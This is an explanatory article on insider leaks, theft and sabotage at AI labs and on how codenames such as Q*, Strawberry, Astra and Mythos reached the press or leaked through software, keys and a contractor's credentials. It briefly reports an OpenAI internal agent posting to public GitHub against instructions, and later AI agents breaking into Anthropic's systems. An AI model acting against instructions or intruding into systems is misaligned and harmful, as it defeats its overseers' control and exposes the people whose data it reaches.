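# Leaks and sabotage by insiders at AI labs, and how project codenames reach outsiders

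## What do AI labs keep secret, and what does a codename protect?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop large AI models. A lab may work on a new model for months before telling anyone outside. During that time, staff often refer to the model by a codename, an internal name that lets them discuss a project without saying what it is. Some codenames become public well before the products do, as OpenAI's Q* and Strawberry did. Insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to a lab's buildings, systems or information, including contractors, can leak these names, and they can also disclose, copy or damage much more important things.

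### What a lab keeps secret

Labs mostly hide five things: model weights, algorithmic secrets, source code, plans (including release dates) and names. These differ a lot in what an outsider gains from them.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone who has the weights, compatible code and enough hardware can run the model, so a thief gets the finished product without doing the research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the potential value of a lab's weights in the billions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would also carry risks similar to those of models whose weights anyone may download, but potentially with none of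 the mitigations, and the thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage a lab to deploy its models safely.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make a model better or cheaper. They include training techniques and architectures (the design of a model's computation, as distinct from its weights). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, says that stolen weights let a thief use one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds later. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they built later much more usable.

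The same study cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute (processing power) language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a rival who acquired eight months of unpublished progress could match a lab's result with half the compute they would otherwise need. The rival would still need that compute, as well as data and capable engineers. A thief without these might find a training recipe hard to use, but could sell it to someone better equipped.

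Methods also leak more easily than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be explained in a few sentences. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can also benefit from learning which approaches failed.

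*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness written in the GPT-4 era, argued that the theft of GPT-4's weights might not matter much, but that labs were already developing the key methods for far stronger systems. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) rated the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use separate scales, and think a lab might reasonably protect its weights more heavily than its methods if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

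Source code overlaps with both weights and methods. A thief needs some of it to run stolen weights, and it contains a lab's methods in working form, so the thief doesn't have to rebuild them from a description. It may also contain passwords and access keys that programmers left there by mistake, which may let the thief into other systems. RAND's 2024 report put the rate of unprotected secrets on GitHub, the code-hosting site, at 5.5 per 1,000 commits (saved changes).

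Plans and release dates are more ordinary commercial secrets. A rival who knows that a lab will launch in March can try to launch in February, or abandon a project that would come second, and a journalist can turn the information into a story. A release date loses most of its value on the day of the announcement, but a research plan stays useful for longer because it shows where the lab expects its progress to come from.

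A codename is worth almost nothing on its own. Labs hide it because of how people inside and outside the lab use it.

### What a codename does

Many people have to cooperate on a new model, and plenty of them do not need to know what is new about it. A codename gives them a shared label, so an engineer can reserve machines and a lawyer can file a contract under that name while only a few people know what the project involves. A codename also gives staff something to call a product before the marketing department chooses its public name.

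Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a formal codeword system for labs. Each restricted area of research gets a unique, "nondescriptive" codeword, which staff use in access controls, confidentiality agreements and everyday messages. Only authorised people can see the list that matches codewords to their content. In the study's invented lab, ALPINE is the team with a valuable training recipe and SUMMIT is the team that prepares data. Someone who hasn't seen the list could overhear that ALPINE is running late without learning that the team has a training recipe.

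A descriptive codename removes that protection. During the Second World War, British intelligence heard of a German radio-navigation system codenamed Wotan. The scientist R. V. Jones asked around, learned that Wotan was a one-eyed god, and guessed that the system used a single radio beam, unlike its predecessors. He was right, and the Royal Air Force worked out how to jam it. The match between name and system later turned out to be a coincidence, so the same reasoning could have misled Jones, but no security officer would want to rely on an outsider guessing wrong. Britain's Ministry of Supply gave its post-war military research projects names that disguised their nature, and the system that replaced these names after 1958 used two letters and three digits instead of words.

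An arbitrary name stops this kind of guessing. But an outsider who learns the name can still search for it, ask a second source about it, and use it to connect separate pieces of information.

Searching is the simplest of these, as a case from the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows. In June 2013 the *Washington Post* published the names of several NSA surveillance programmes, including NUCLEON and MARINA. Nobody could work out from the word "marina" what the programme did, but Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union found that such names worked as search terms on LinkedIn. According to Techdirt's *Discovering Names Of Secret NSA Surveillance Programs Via LinkedIn* (2013), one profile that came up listed both names among more than twenty tools and resources, including unfamiliar ones such as TRAFFICTHIEF and WEBCANDID.

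A group called Transparency Toolkit later automated the search. Its search terms included codewords from the documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA, as group member M. C. McGrath explained in 32C3's *Collect It All*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany. The resulting database covered more than 27,000 people. In Sophos' *Database taps LinkedIn, serves up profiles of 27,000 SIGINT workers*, McGrath explained that people need jobs and have to show what they can do, so they list secret tools on their CVs alongside Microsoft Word. By comparing which skills and programme names appeared together, the group drew inferences about programmes it had not seen mentioned anywhere else, though a codeword on a CV is weak evidence of what a programme does. The group also claimed to have found previously unknown codewords, in a statement included in Techdirt's *Transparency Watch Releases Searchable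 Database Of 27,000 US Intelligence Workers* (2015).

A codename also helps an outsider ask better questions. An employee can easily brush off "Are you working on anything new?" A question about a named project is harder to deflect, because the person asking seems to know about it already, and a correction or a flat "no comment" may be informative. Intelligence services use the term "elicitation" for drawing information out of people through conversation that seems innocent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are particularly vulnerable to it, because their field values open discussion and they may not realise which technical details their employer considers secret.

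Joining fragments takes more patience. Suppose that a lab has a project with the arbitrary codename Heron, and that an outsider comes across three harmless things:

- a calendar entry that reads "Heron launch review, 14 January"
- a team list with five people under "Heron" and no description of their work
- a booking sheet that reserves 8,000 chips for "Heron" for three weeks in November

The calendar entry gives a date for something unknown. The team list reveals little until the outsider looks up the five people and finds that four have published research on synthetic speech. The booking is far larger than a small experiment would need. Together, the documents suggest that the lab is training a large speech model in November and will decide in mid-January whether to launch it. That guess might be wrong, since the speech researchers could have changed fields, but it is much better than any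 one of the documents would support.

Only the word "Heron" connects the three. If the people who run the computing cluster had used a different name, the outsider could not have tied the booking to the team. The lab's own staff could not have done so either without a list matching the two names, which somebody would have to maintain and guard. Because everybody in a lab uses the same codename for a project, both staff and outsiders can use it to connect information about that project.

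Governments have had the same difficulty with their own secrets. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a US executive order that allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they revealed "an additional association or relationship" that met the standards for classification. A later order has replaced that one, but LegalFix's *§ 1203.302* reproduces the 2019 edition of a federal regulation that contains the same rule. Officials have sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles on these grounds, because the lists showed trends in military research. A chapter on classification hosted by FAS raises the objection that classifying the official list would seem to achieve little if an adversary can collect the items and compile the same list. A lab has the same problem, because restricting access to its master list of codenames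 does nothing about a codename that someone has already seen in a calendar entry.

### Leak, exposure, theft and sabotage

When confidential information gets out, people tend to call it a leak, however it happened. Asking whether the insider disclosed it on purpose, and whom they meant to benefit, helps distinguish these cases.

| Term | Did the insider intend it? | Whom did they mean to serve? |
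|---|---|---|
| Leak | Yes. They disclose information to someone outside without permission. | Often the public or the recipient, sometimes themselves |
| Accidental exposure | No. A mistake puts information within an outsider's reach. | Nobody |
| Theft | Yes. They take or copy information for someone with no right to it. | Themselves, a rival company or a state |
| Sabotage | Yes. They damage or alter a lab's models, code, data or systems. | A rival, a cause or their own grievance |
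| Whistleblowing | Yes. They report wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. | The public, or the people at risk |

An employee leaks a training recipe by sending it to a newspaper, and steals it by taking it along to found a competitor. Having permission to read the recipe doesn't excuse either act. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an insider with legitimate access as acting without authorisation once they transfer the material to an unauthorised party.

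Unlike a leak or theft, sabotage doesn't require anything to leave the lab. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (only the right people can see the information) from integrity (nobody has tampered with it). Leaks and theft breach confidentiality, while sabotage breaches integrity. The RAND study is almost entirely about confidentiality, so its list of 44 ways to obtain a lab's methods is of limited help against tampering.

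According to RAND's 2024 report, more than 11 per cent of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. That figure covers organisations of all kinds, and the share at AI labs may be higher or lower. Some accidental disclosures are deliberately brought about by someone trying to steal a secret. For example, a researcher at a conference might say too much to a friendly stranger who turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service.

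Whistleblowing is the most contested term in the table, because an employer and an employee can describe the same act differently. If an engineer gives a journalist an internal memo showing that the lab skipped a safety test, the lab calls this a leak because nobody authorised it, and the engineer calls it whistleblowing because the public had an interest in knowing. Both may be right, since "leak" refers to the missing permission and "whistleblowing" to the purpose. Whether the law protects the engineer depends on what the memo contains and who received it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the fairly basic measures that a security-conscious lab should have, at the second of their five levels. They mean protection for staff who report security concerns, including abuses by other insiders, so it is much less certain that the measure would cover the engineer.

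## How does a codename pass from an internal team to the press?

News stories about unreleased AI models often attribute their information to "people familiar with the matter". This could be an engineer, a board member or someone who saw a demonstration, and readers can't tell whether that person had permission to talk. The public record therefore shows what reporters learned and how the company reacted much more clearly than who told them. Three OpenAI codenames, Q*, Strawberry and Astra, are documented well enough to trace.

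### Q*

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Just after his return, Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that several staff researchers wrote to the board before the firing, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story connected the letter to a secret project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". The achievement sounded modest, since the sources claimed that Q* had solved grade-school mathematics, according to *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023).

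The same two people told Reuters the letter was one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances, which included concern about commercialising advances before understanding their consequences. Capital Brief's *Letter about AI 'breakthrough' prompted ousting of Altman* notes that Reuters had not seen the letter. The Information, a technology news site, published its own story about Q* that night. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* quotes The Information's report that some staff doubted whether OpenAI had proper safeguards for commercialising such advanced models.

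Others soon disputed the report about the letter. Reuters had reported that Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, told employees about a letter that "precipitated the board's actions". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton said in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter also told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and, in a passage 9to5Mac quoted, that research progress had played no part in the firing. Platformer also reported that the board had received no letter about Q*. Two people familiar with the board's thinking said the same in The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), and added that it wasn't clear anyone had ever written one.

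These denials may not be independent, because none of the outlets named its sources and all three could have spoken to the same one or two people. The denials were also about the letter, not the project. When The Verge later asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to comment further. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q\* project* took this as indirect confirmation, since Altman could have dismissed an invented story. That seems to me the right reading of "leak", but the remark confirms only that a project existed.

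Outsiders had little technical detail, so they tried to work out the design from the name, much as R. V. Jones had done with Wotan. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, passed on the hypothesis that OpenAI had combined Q-learning with A\* ("A-star"), and suggested that Google DeepMind was working on something similar. Q-learning is a method used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. A\* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. The hypothesis was based on little more than the name and the report that Q\* could do mathematics.

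The name also changed how people interpreted what they had already heard. The day before he was fired, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Without the name, this was a fairly ordinary boast from a chief executive, but after the Reuters story, Hetzner suggested that Altman might have been talking about Q*.

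### Strawberry

In July 2024 Reuters published a second codename in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. This time its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a copy of an internal OpenAI document, which it had seen in May. The document described a plan to use Strawberry models for research. OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out what the company called "deep research", with help from a "computer-using agent" that could act on what it found. OpenAI was training and testing the models on a "deep-research" dataset, and planned to try them on the work of software and machine learning engineers.

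Reuters was unusually open about the gaps. It could not establish:

- the exact date of the document
- how close Strawberry was to release
- what the "deep-research" dataset contained
- how long the "extended period" was over which the models were supposed to work
- whether Strawberry was the project that OpenAI had demonstrated at a company-wide meeting that week, which Bloomberg had reported

The document described what Strawberry was for but not how it worked, which the person familiar with the matter said was a tightly kept secret even inside OpenAI. Reuters' sources said that Strawberry involved a special form of post-training (adjusting a model after its main training) and resembled Self-Taught Reasoner, a method Stanford researchers developed in 2022 in which a model generates its own training data. A rival would have learned roughly what approach OpenAI was taking, but would still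 have had to work out how to implement it successfully.

Reuters stated, without attributing this to a source, that Strawberry was formerly known as Q*. Separately, two sources described watching demonstrations earlier that year of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*. It answered science and mathematics questions that were beyond the commercial models of the time. OpenAI's spokesperson talked about reasoning research in general and did not directly address questions about Strawberry.

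OpenAI's reason for changing the name isn't known. In *'Strawberry' Fields of Research*, Siegler called Q* a "comically awful" choice for a project that was supposed to stay unnoticed, and thought Strawberry was much better. But a new codename only protects a project until someone connects it to the old one. Once Reuters connected the two, readers could apply eight months of reporting and speculation about Q* to Strawberry.

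Siegler also wondered why Reuters saw the document in May but published the story only in July, and guessed that it had spent the time on further reporting. Reuters did not explain the delay, but the guess fits the story, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI researchers and on four people who had heard OpenAI's pitches to outside parties.

### Astra, and who may know a name

The Information reported the name Astra before OpenAI had released the models, citing three people familiar with the plans. *OpenAI向美国监管机构演示新一代"Astra"AI模型*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, dates the story to 31 July 2026. The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*, describes Astra as the tentative name of a family of models that could coordinate several AI agents on long tasks. OpenAI had not decided whether to sell them as GPT-6 or as a version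 of GPT-5, and had set no release date.

Altman was showing Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington that same week. Plenty of people outside a project team can therefore hear about an unreleased model with the lab's full approval. The three cases suggest this list:

- **Staff.** Some build the model, and others see it at company meetings or help to prepare its launch.
- **Executives and directors.** They approve budgets and oversee risks, although in the case of Q* the parties disagree about what the board was told.
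- **Officials.** Altman later confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed Astra before release. The review was voluntary, and the process can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.
- **Partners and developers.** OpenAI was hinting at better reasoning to outside parties months before it released anything, as the four people who spoke to Reuters described.
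- **Testers.** OpenAI was already testing the Astra models when The Information wrote about them. Testers may work for the lab or for an outside organisation.

Someone in any of these groups could also learn what a model does without learning its codename. For example, Reuters did not report that the developers who heard OpenAI's pitches also heard the name "Strawberry". None of the stories identifies which group its sources came from, and Altman's presence in Washington when the name came out is not evidence that an official disclosed it.

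OpenAI kept the name and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The early story had therefore revealed part of the product's public name about five weeks before the release. A press report on Astra's architecture, covered in a later section, followed later that month.

### From one source to many

A codename can reach the press when someone who knows it tells a reporter or lets the reporter see a document. The reporter then looks for evidence to confirm it. Reuters had two people as sources for Q*, and a person and a document for Strawberry. The Information had three people for Astra. Some codenames become public through software, without a human source, and the next section covers those.

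Reporters normally ask a company for comment before publishing, which can spread the codename further inside the company. According to Hetzner, one of Reuters' sources said that Murati acknowledged Q* in a memo to employees after the agency got in touch. Some employees may have first learned of Q* from the memo, which would have increased the number of people who could discuss it.

Once a story is published, everyone else who knows something has a reason to respond. With Q*, people contacted by other outlets disputed the letter, and Altman's complaint about a leak strengthened the evidence that the project existed.

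The stories give little evidence about the sources' motives. Reuters explained that the four people who had heard OpenAI's pitches wanted anonymity because they weren't authorised to discuss private matters, but it didn't explain why they talked. Concern about safety might lead a researcher to write to the board, but the people who told Reuters about the letter may not have shared that concern.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

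A lab usually has to tell more people about a model as its launch approaches, and each of them might disclose it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, offers a simple way to think about this. David Robert Grimes wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. A simplified version of his model is:

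P = 1 − exp(−Npt)

P is the chance that at least one person has disclosed the secret after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that a given person among them discloses it in a year. The expected number of disclosures is Npt. The chance of none is then exp(−Npt), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−Npt).

Suppose p is 0.2 per cent, a figure invented for this example. With 20 people, the expected number of disclosures in a year is 0.04, and the chance of at least one is about 4 per cent. With 500 people, the expected number is 1, and the chance is about 63 per cent.

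| People who know | One month | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% | 11% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 18% | 45% |
| 500 | 8% | 63% | 95% |

The risk of disclosure depends as much on how long people know a codename as on how many people know it. Telling 500 people a month before launch carries about the same risk as trusting 20 people for two years. If 20 people work on a model for eleven months and the lab then tells 500 people for the twelfth, the chance of a disclosure over the year is about 11 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the expected disclosures fall in the final month.

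Grimes's own equation is slightly different. He used the chance that at least one of N people discloses the secret in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the expected number of disclosures per year. This makes almost no difference for 20 people, but for 500 it gives about 47 per cent instead of 63, because a probability, unlike an expected number, cannot exceed 1.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out in real life:

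- the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, with 30,000 people over 6 years
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, with 6,700 people over 25 years
- misleading forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people over 6 years

Grimes estimated p by assuming that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The first two cases gave a p of about 0.0004 per cent a year, and the FBI case gave about 0.025 per cent. The invented 0.2 per cent is eight times the higher figure and almost 500 times the lower one. For 500 people over a year, his estimates give a chance of disclosure between 0.2 per cent and about 12 per cent, so the formula is of little use for forecasting leaks at a lab without an estimate of p for that lab.

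Critics have questioned almost every number that went into these estimates. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. He did this deliberately, because a larger group makes p smaller and so gives conspiracy theories the benefit of the doubt. That makes sense when arguing that a huge secret would have come out, but a lab that relied on the same figure would underestimate its own risk. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that people talk more often than the estimates imply.

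Another problem pushes the estimate the other way, because all three secrets came out and, as Hagen (2022) argued in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes acknowledged that this might make p too high, but thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it. Hagen also objected to Grimes's figure of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when he considered the study to have become unethical, but the deception began in 1932 and lasted about 40 years.

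Readers also found a mathematical error within days. Grimes had tried to model groups that shrink as their members die, and some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time. That is impossible because a secret can't become secret again once it has come out, as nmrqip (2016) explained in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time as the group changes. His main conclusions stayed the same because they assumed a group of constant size.

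The calculation also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk and that p stays constant, which is unrealistic inside a company. An event like Altman's firing affects the whole staff at once, and a published story may encourage some people to speak while making others more careful. Suppose that p is 0.1 per cent in nine years out of ten and 1.1 per cent in the tenth, when the company is in turmoil. The average is still 0.2 per cent, but for 500 people, the chance of a disclosure in a year picked at random is now about 45 per cent instead of 63. In the bad year, a disclosure is almost certain and the lab should expect five or six. Because clustered leaks leave more years with none, a year without leaks is weak evidence that a lab can keep its secrets.

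People also differ in how likely they are to talk to an outsider, and the same person can change. Hagen notes that some people keep secrets professionally, and that an organisation can divide up a project so that few people know enough to expose it. Two of the men in Grimes's examples first raised their concerns internally. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work, and Peter Buxtun went to the press about Tuskegee after managers failed to take his worries seriously. They presumably became more likely to talk to an outsider each time someone ignored them.

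Finally, the formula gives the chance of at least one disclosure, but a reporter may want a second source before publishing a codename. If two people had to disclose it independently within a year, the chance with p at 0.2 per cent would fall to less than one in a thousand for a group of 20, and to about 26 per cent for a group of 500. In practice, the second disclosure is much easier to get, because a reporter who already has the name can ask about it directly.

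## How do codenames become public when nobody leaks them?

Q*, Strawberry and Astra reached the press through people who talked to journalists. Other codenames have become public because a lab's own software or website displayed them, so a public codename doesn't prove that anyone leaked it.

### How a name gets into public software

A program needs an exact label for the model it uses, even if people avoid saying the model's codename in front of outsiders. Developers use a lab's models through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests from other programs. Each request contains a model identifier, a short text such as "gpt-6-astra" that determines which model handles the request. To test an unreleased model in its real products, a lab has to give that model an identifier too, and the easiest choice is the name its engineers already use.

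The name can then spread to places that outsiders can reach:

- A menu of test models may sit behind a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on for some users and off for others. If someone sets the flag wrongly, customers see the menu.
- Companies distribute software as packages of files, and a package may contain files meant only for the programmers.
- Staff write launch announcements in advance, often in the same system that runs the public website.
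- An access key works like a password for programs. Anyone who finds one can use whatever its owner can, which may include unreleased models.
- Bills and usage records list the models that a customer's requests went to.

OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, its coding tool, on GitHub, and the version that customers install includes a file of information about models. In a routine update in July 2026, a contributor changed the entries for GPT-5.6, including the model's instructions and the amount of text it can handle (sayan-oai, *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*). OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6, but if someone added an unreleased model to the file too early, every customer who installed the update would receive its name.

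Companies outside AI make similar mistakes. In 2018, the names of new iPhones appeared in a public file on Apple's website hours before the launch (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*).

### Glacier, Arcanine and other names in Codex

On 22 April 2026, some customers with Pro accounts found several unfamiliar names in Codex's model menu. Users shared screenshots and a video. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology site, listed GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha". KOCPC, another technology site, also reported Heisenberg, which the menu described as a model for life sciences research. Some of the other descriptions were jokes, such as one saying that arcanine, which shares its name with a Pokémon, had a "legendary appetite" for starchy foods.

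A configuration error also let people use one of the models, Arcanine, for about 47 minutes before OpenAI restricted access, according to *OpenAI revela GPT-5.5 tras errores, pistas en X y un frenesí*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the next day, confirming the name. It had said nothing about the model when Times of AI covered the menu, and it does not appear to have explained the error since, so three popular claims remain unconfirmed.

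One explanation is that OpenAI accidentally moved an internal test system onto its public servers. KOCPC quoted a user who thought this was "most likely" the cause. *Inside the OpenAI Codex Leak*, a summary by Top Architect republished on a site for programmers, presented it as fact.

Top Architect also passed on speculation that Glacier had a fundamentally new architecture. The evidence was the name, the slogan "Intelligence that moves continents" and a remark by Altman about future architectures. People had similarly tried to work out the design of Q* from its name.

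Finally, some people suspected that OpenAI had staged the mistake to attract attention. OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.5 that week. Excélsior reports that the day before the launch, the company posted on X "NS41", which is "5.5" in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text. But this isn't evidence that OpenAI also wanted people to see Glacier and Heisenberg.

More names came out through Codex later in the year. On 3 September, identifiers reportedly linked Astra to GPT-6, but OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same day, so outsiders had a few hours' notice at most. According to *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a user posted a usage breakdown in early November showing 80 per cent for gpt-6-astra and 19.8 per cent for gpt-6.2-astra. The article also claimed that the new version fixed safety problems in GPT-6.1, which a usage record can't show. Days later, EconoTimes'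 *Codex Usage Records Surface 'gpt-6.2-astra' Identifier* (2026) still described OpenAI's possible new models as unverified.

The same Chinese article reported that the name Claude Mythos 5.5 had appeared in code published by Anthropic and in a catalogue run by Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If that is right, a lab also has to worry about its partners' websites, because partners prepare for launches too.

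### Claude Mythos and Claude Code

Anthropic had already exposed the name of an earlier Mythos model and many details about it. On 26 March 2026, Fortune published two stories about draft material that Anthropic had left where outsiders could read it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, described a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos. The draft also used the name Capybara for a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and the two names appeared to refer to the same model. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was expensive to run, and considered it far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities. A small group of organisations would get it first.

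Nolan explained in the other story that the draft was one of close to 3,000 unpublished files. Most were discarded images and logos, but the files also included plans for a private retreat for chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic's content management system, the software it used to prepare and publish web pages, made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Security professionals who examined the files thought staff had forgotten to mark them private.

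Two researchers, Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the documents. Anthropic blocked access to them the day Fortune told it about the problem. It blamed "human error", called the files early drafts, and said they did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. It also confirmed that it was testing the model.

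Fortune did not establish how long the draft had been available. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a blogger's investigation, found that someone at Anthropic had created the draft on 13 March and last edited it the same day. Outsiders could have had up to 13 days to find it. The blogger also noticed that the system kept old versions of the draft, which anyone could still read after it was deleted. Anthropic replied to the blogger's email in nine minutes and had fixed the problem by the next morning.

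A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Companies normally compress such code into a form that computers can run but people struggle to read. Version 2.1.88 came with a source map, a file that allows anyone to reverse this. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found it on 31 March and announced it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

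The package contained around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, but no model weights. *Inside Claude Code* dates its release to 30 March and reports that Anthropic promptly removed it, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times. Anthropic had no practical way to recover the copies.

The code also revealed names. Paz told Nolan (2026) that it contained further evidence of Capybara (*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). *Inside Claude Code* lists Kairos and autoDream among possible future features. According to BeyondMachines, a cybersecurity site, the published code included an "Undercover Mode", meant to stop Claude from revealing internal codenames when Anthropic's employees used it on public software projects. If so, Anthropic had anticipated that software might reveal its codenames.

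Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. If the company is right, the checks themselves were inadequate. The risk was already known, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

### xAI's access keys

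An access key can expose a whole list of models at once. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left one in a public GitHub repository. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys first publicised the exposure. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), which spoke to GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys.

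GitGuardian's automated system had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its reward programme for people who report security flaws. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub. Neither xAI nor the employee answered KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

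Some of the identifiers gave away a good deal:

- grok-2.5V, apparently an unreleased model
- research-grok-2p5v-1018, a development version
- tweet-rejector
- grok-spacex-2024-11-04

"Tweet-rejector" suggests what the model was for. The last name refers to another of Musk's companies and includes what looks like a date. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought xAI had trained some of the models further on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Engineers have good reason to choose such descriptive names, since somebody managing 60 models needs to find the right one quickly.

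Someone with the key could also have sent requests to the models, which is more serious than knowing their names. Another key became public that July, when Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), put a script containing an xAI key on GitHub. In *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs*, Apostol counted 52 models that the key gave access to.

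In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal AI agent had posted to public GitHub against instructions. Software with an insider's access caused this exposure, so a lab has to control what both its agents and its employees can publish.

### Access to Mythos through a contractor

By April 2026 Anthropic had publicly announced Mythos but given access to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

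The group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, but it still had to find Mythos. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the group made an educated guess about the model's location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the group's knowledge of that format to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Old names that seemed to have lost their value therefore helped outsiders locate a new model.

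A guessable location should do little harm if the system also checks each user's permissions, but the contractor's credentials apparently got the group past that check.

The person who spoke to Bloomberg claimed the group only wanted to play with new models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that its members had used Mythos to build simple websites and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. It does not seem to have published the outcome of the investigation.

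This case is harder to classify than the others. If the contractor knowingly let the group use their credentials, an insider deliberately gave outsiders access to Mythos, even though no one disclosed a secret name. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, as saying such an incident "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access.

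Outsiders have also broken in without an insider's help. In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code in less than 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. That October, a start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

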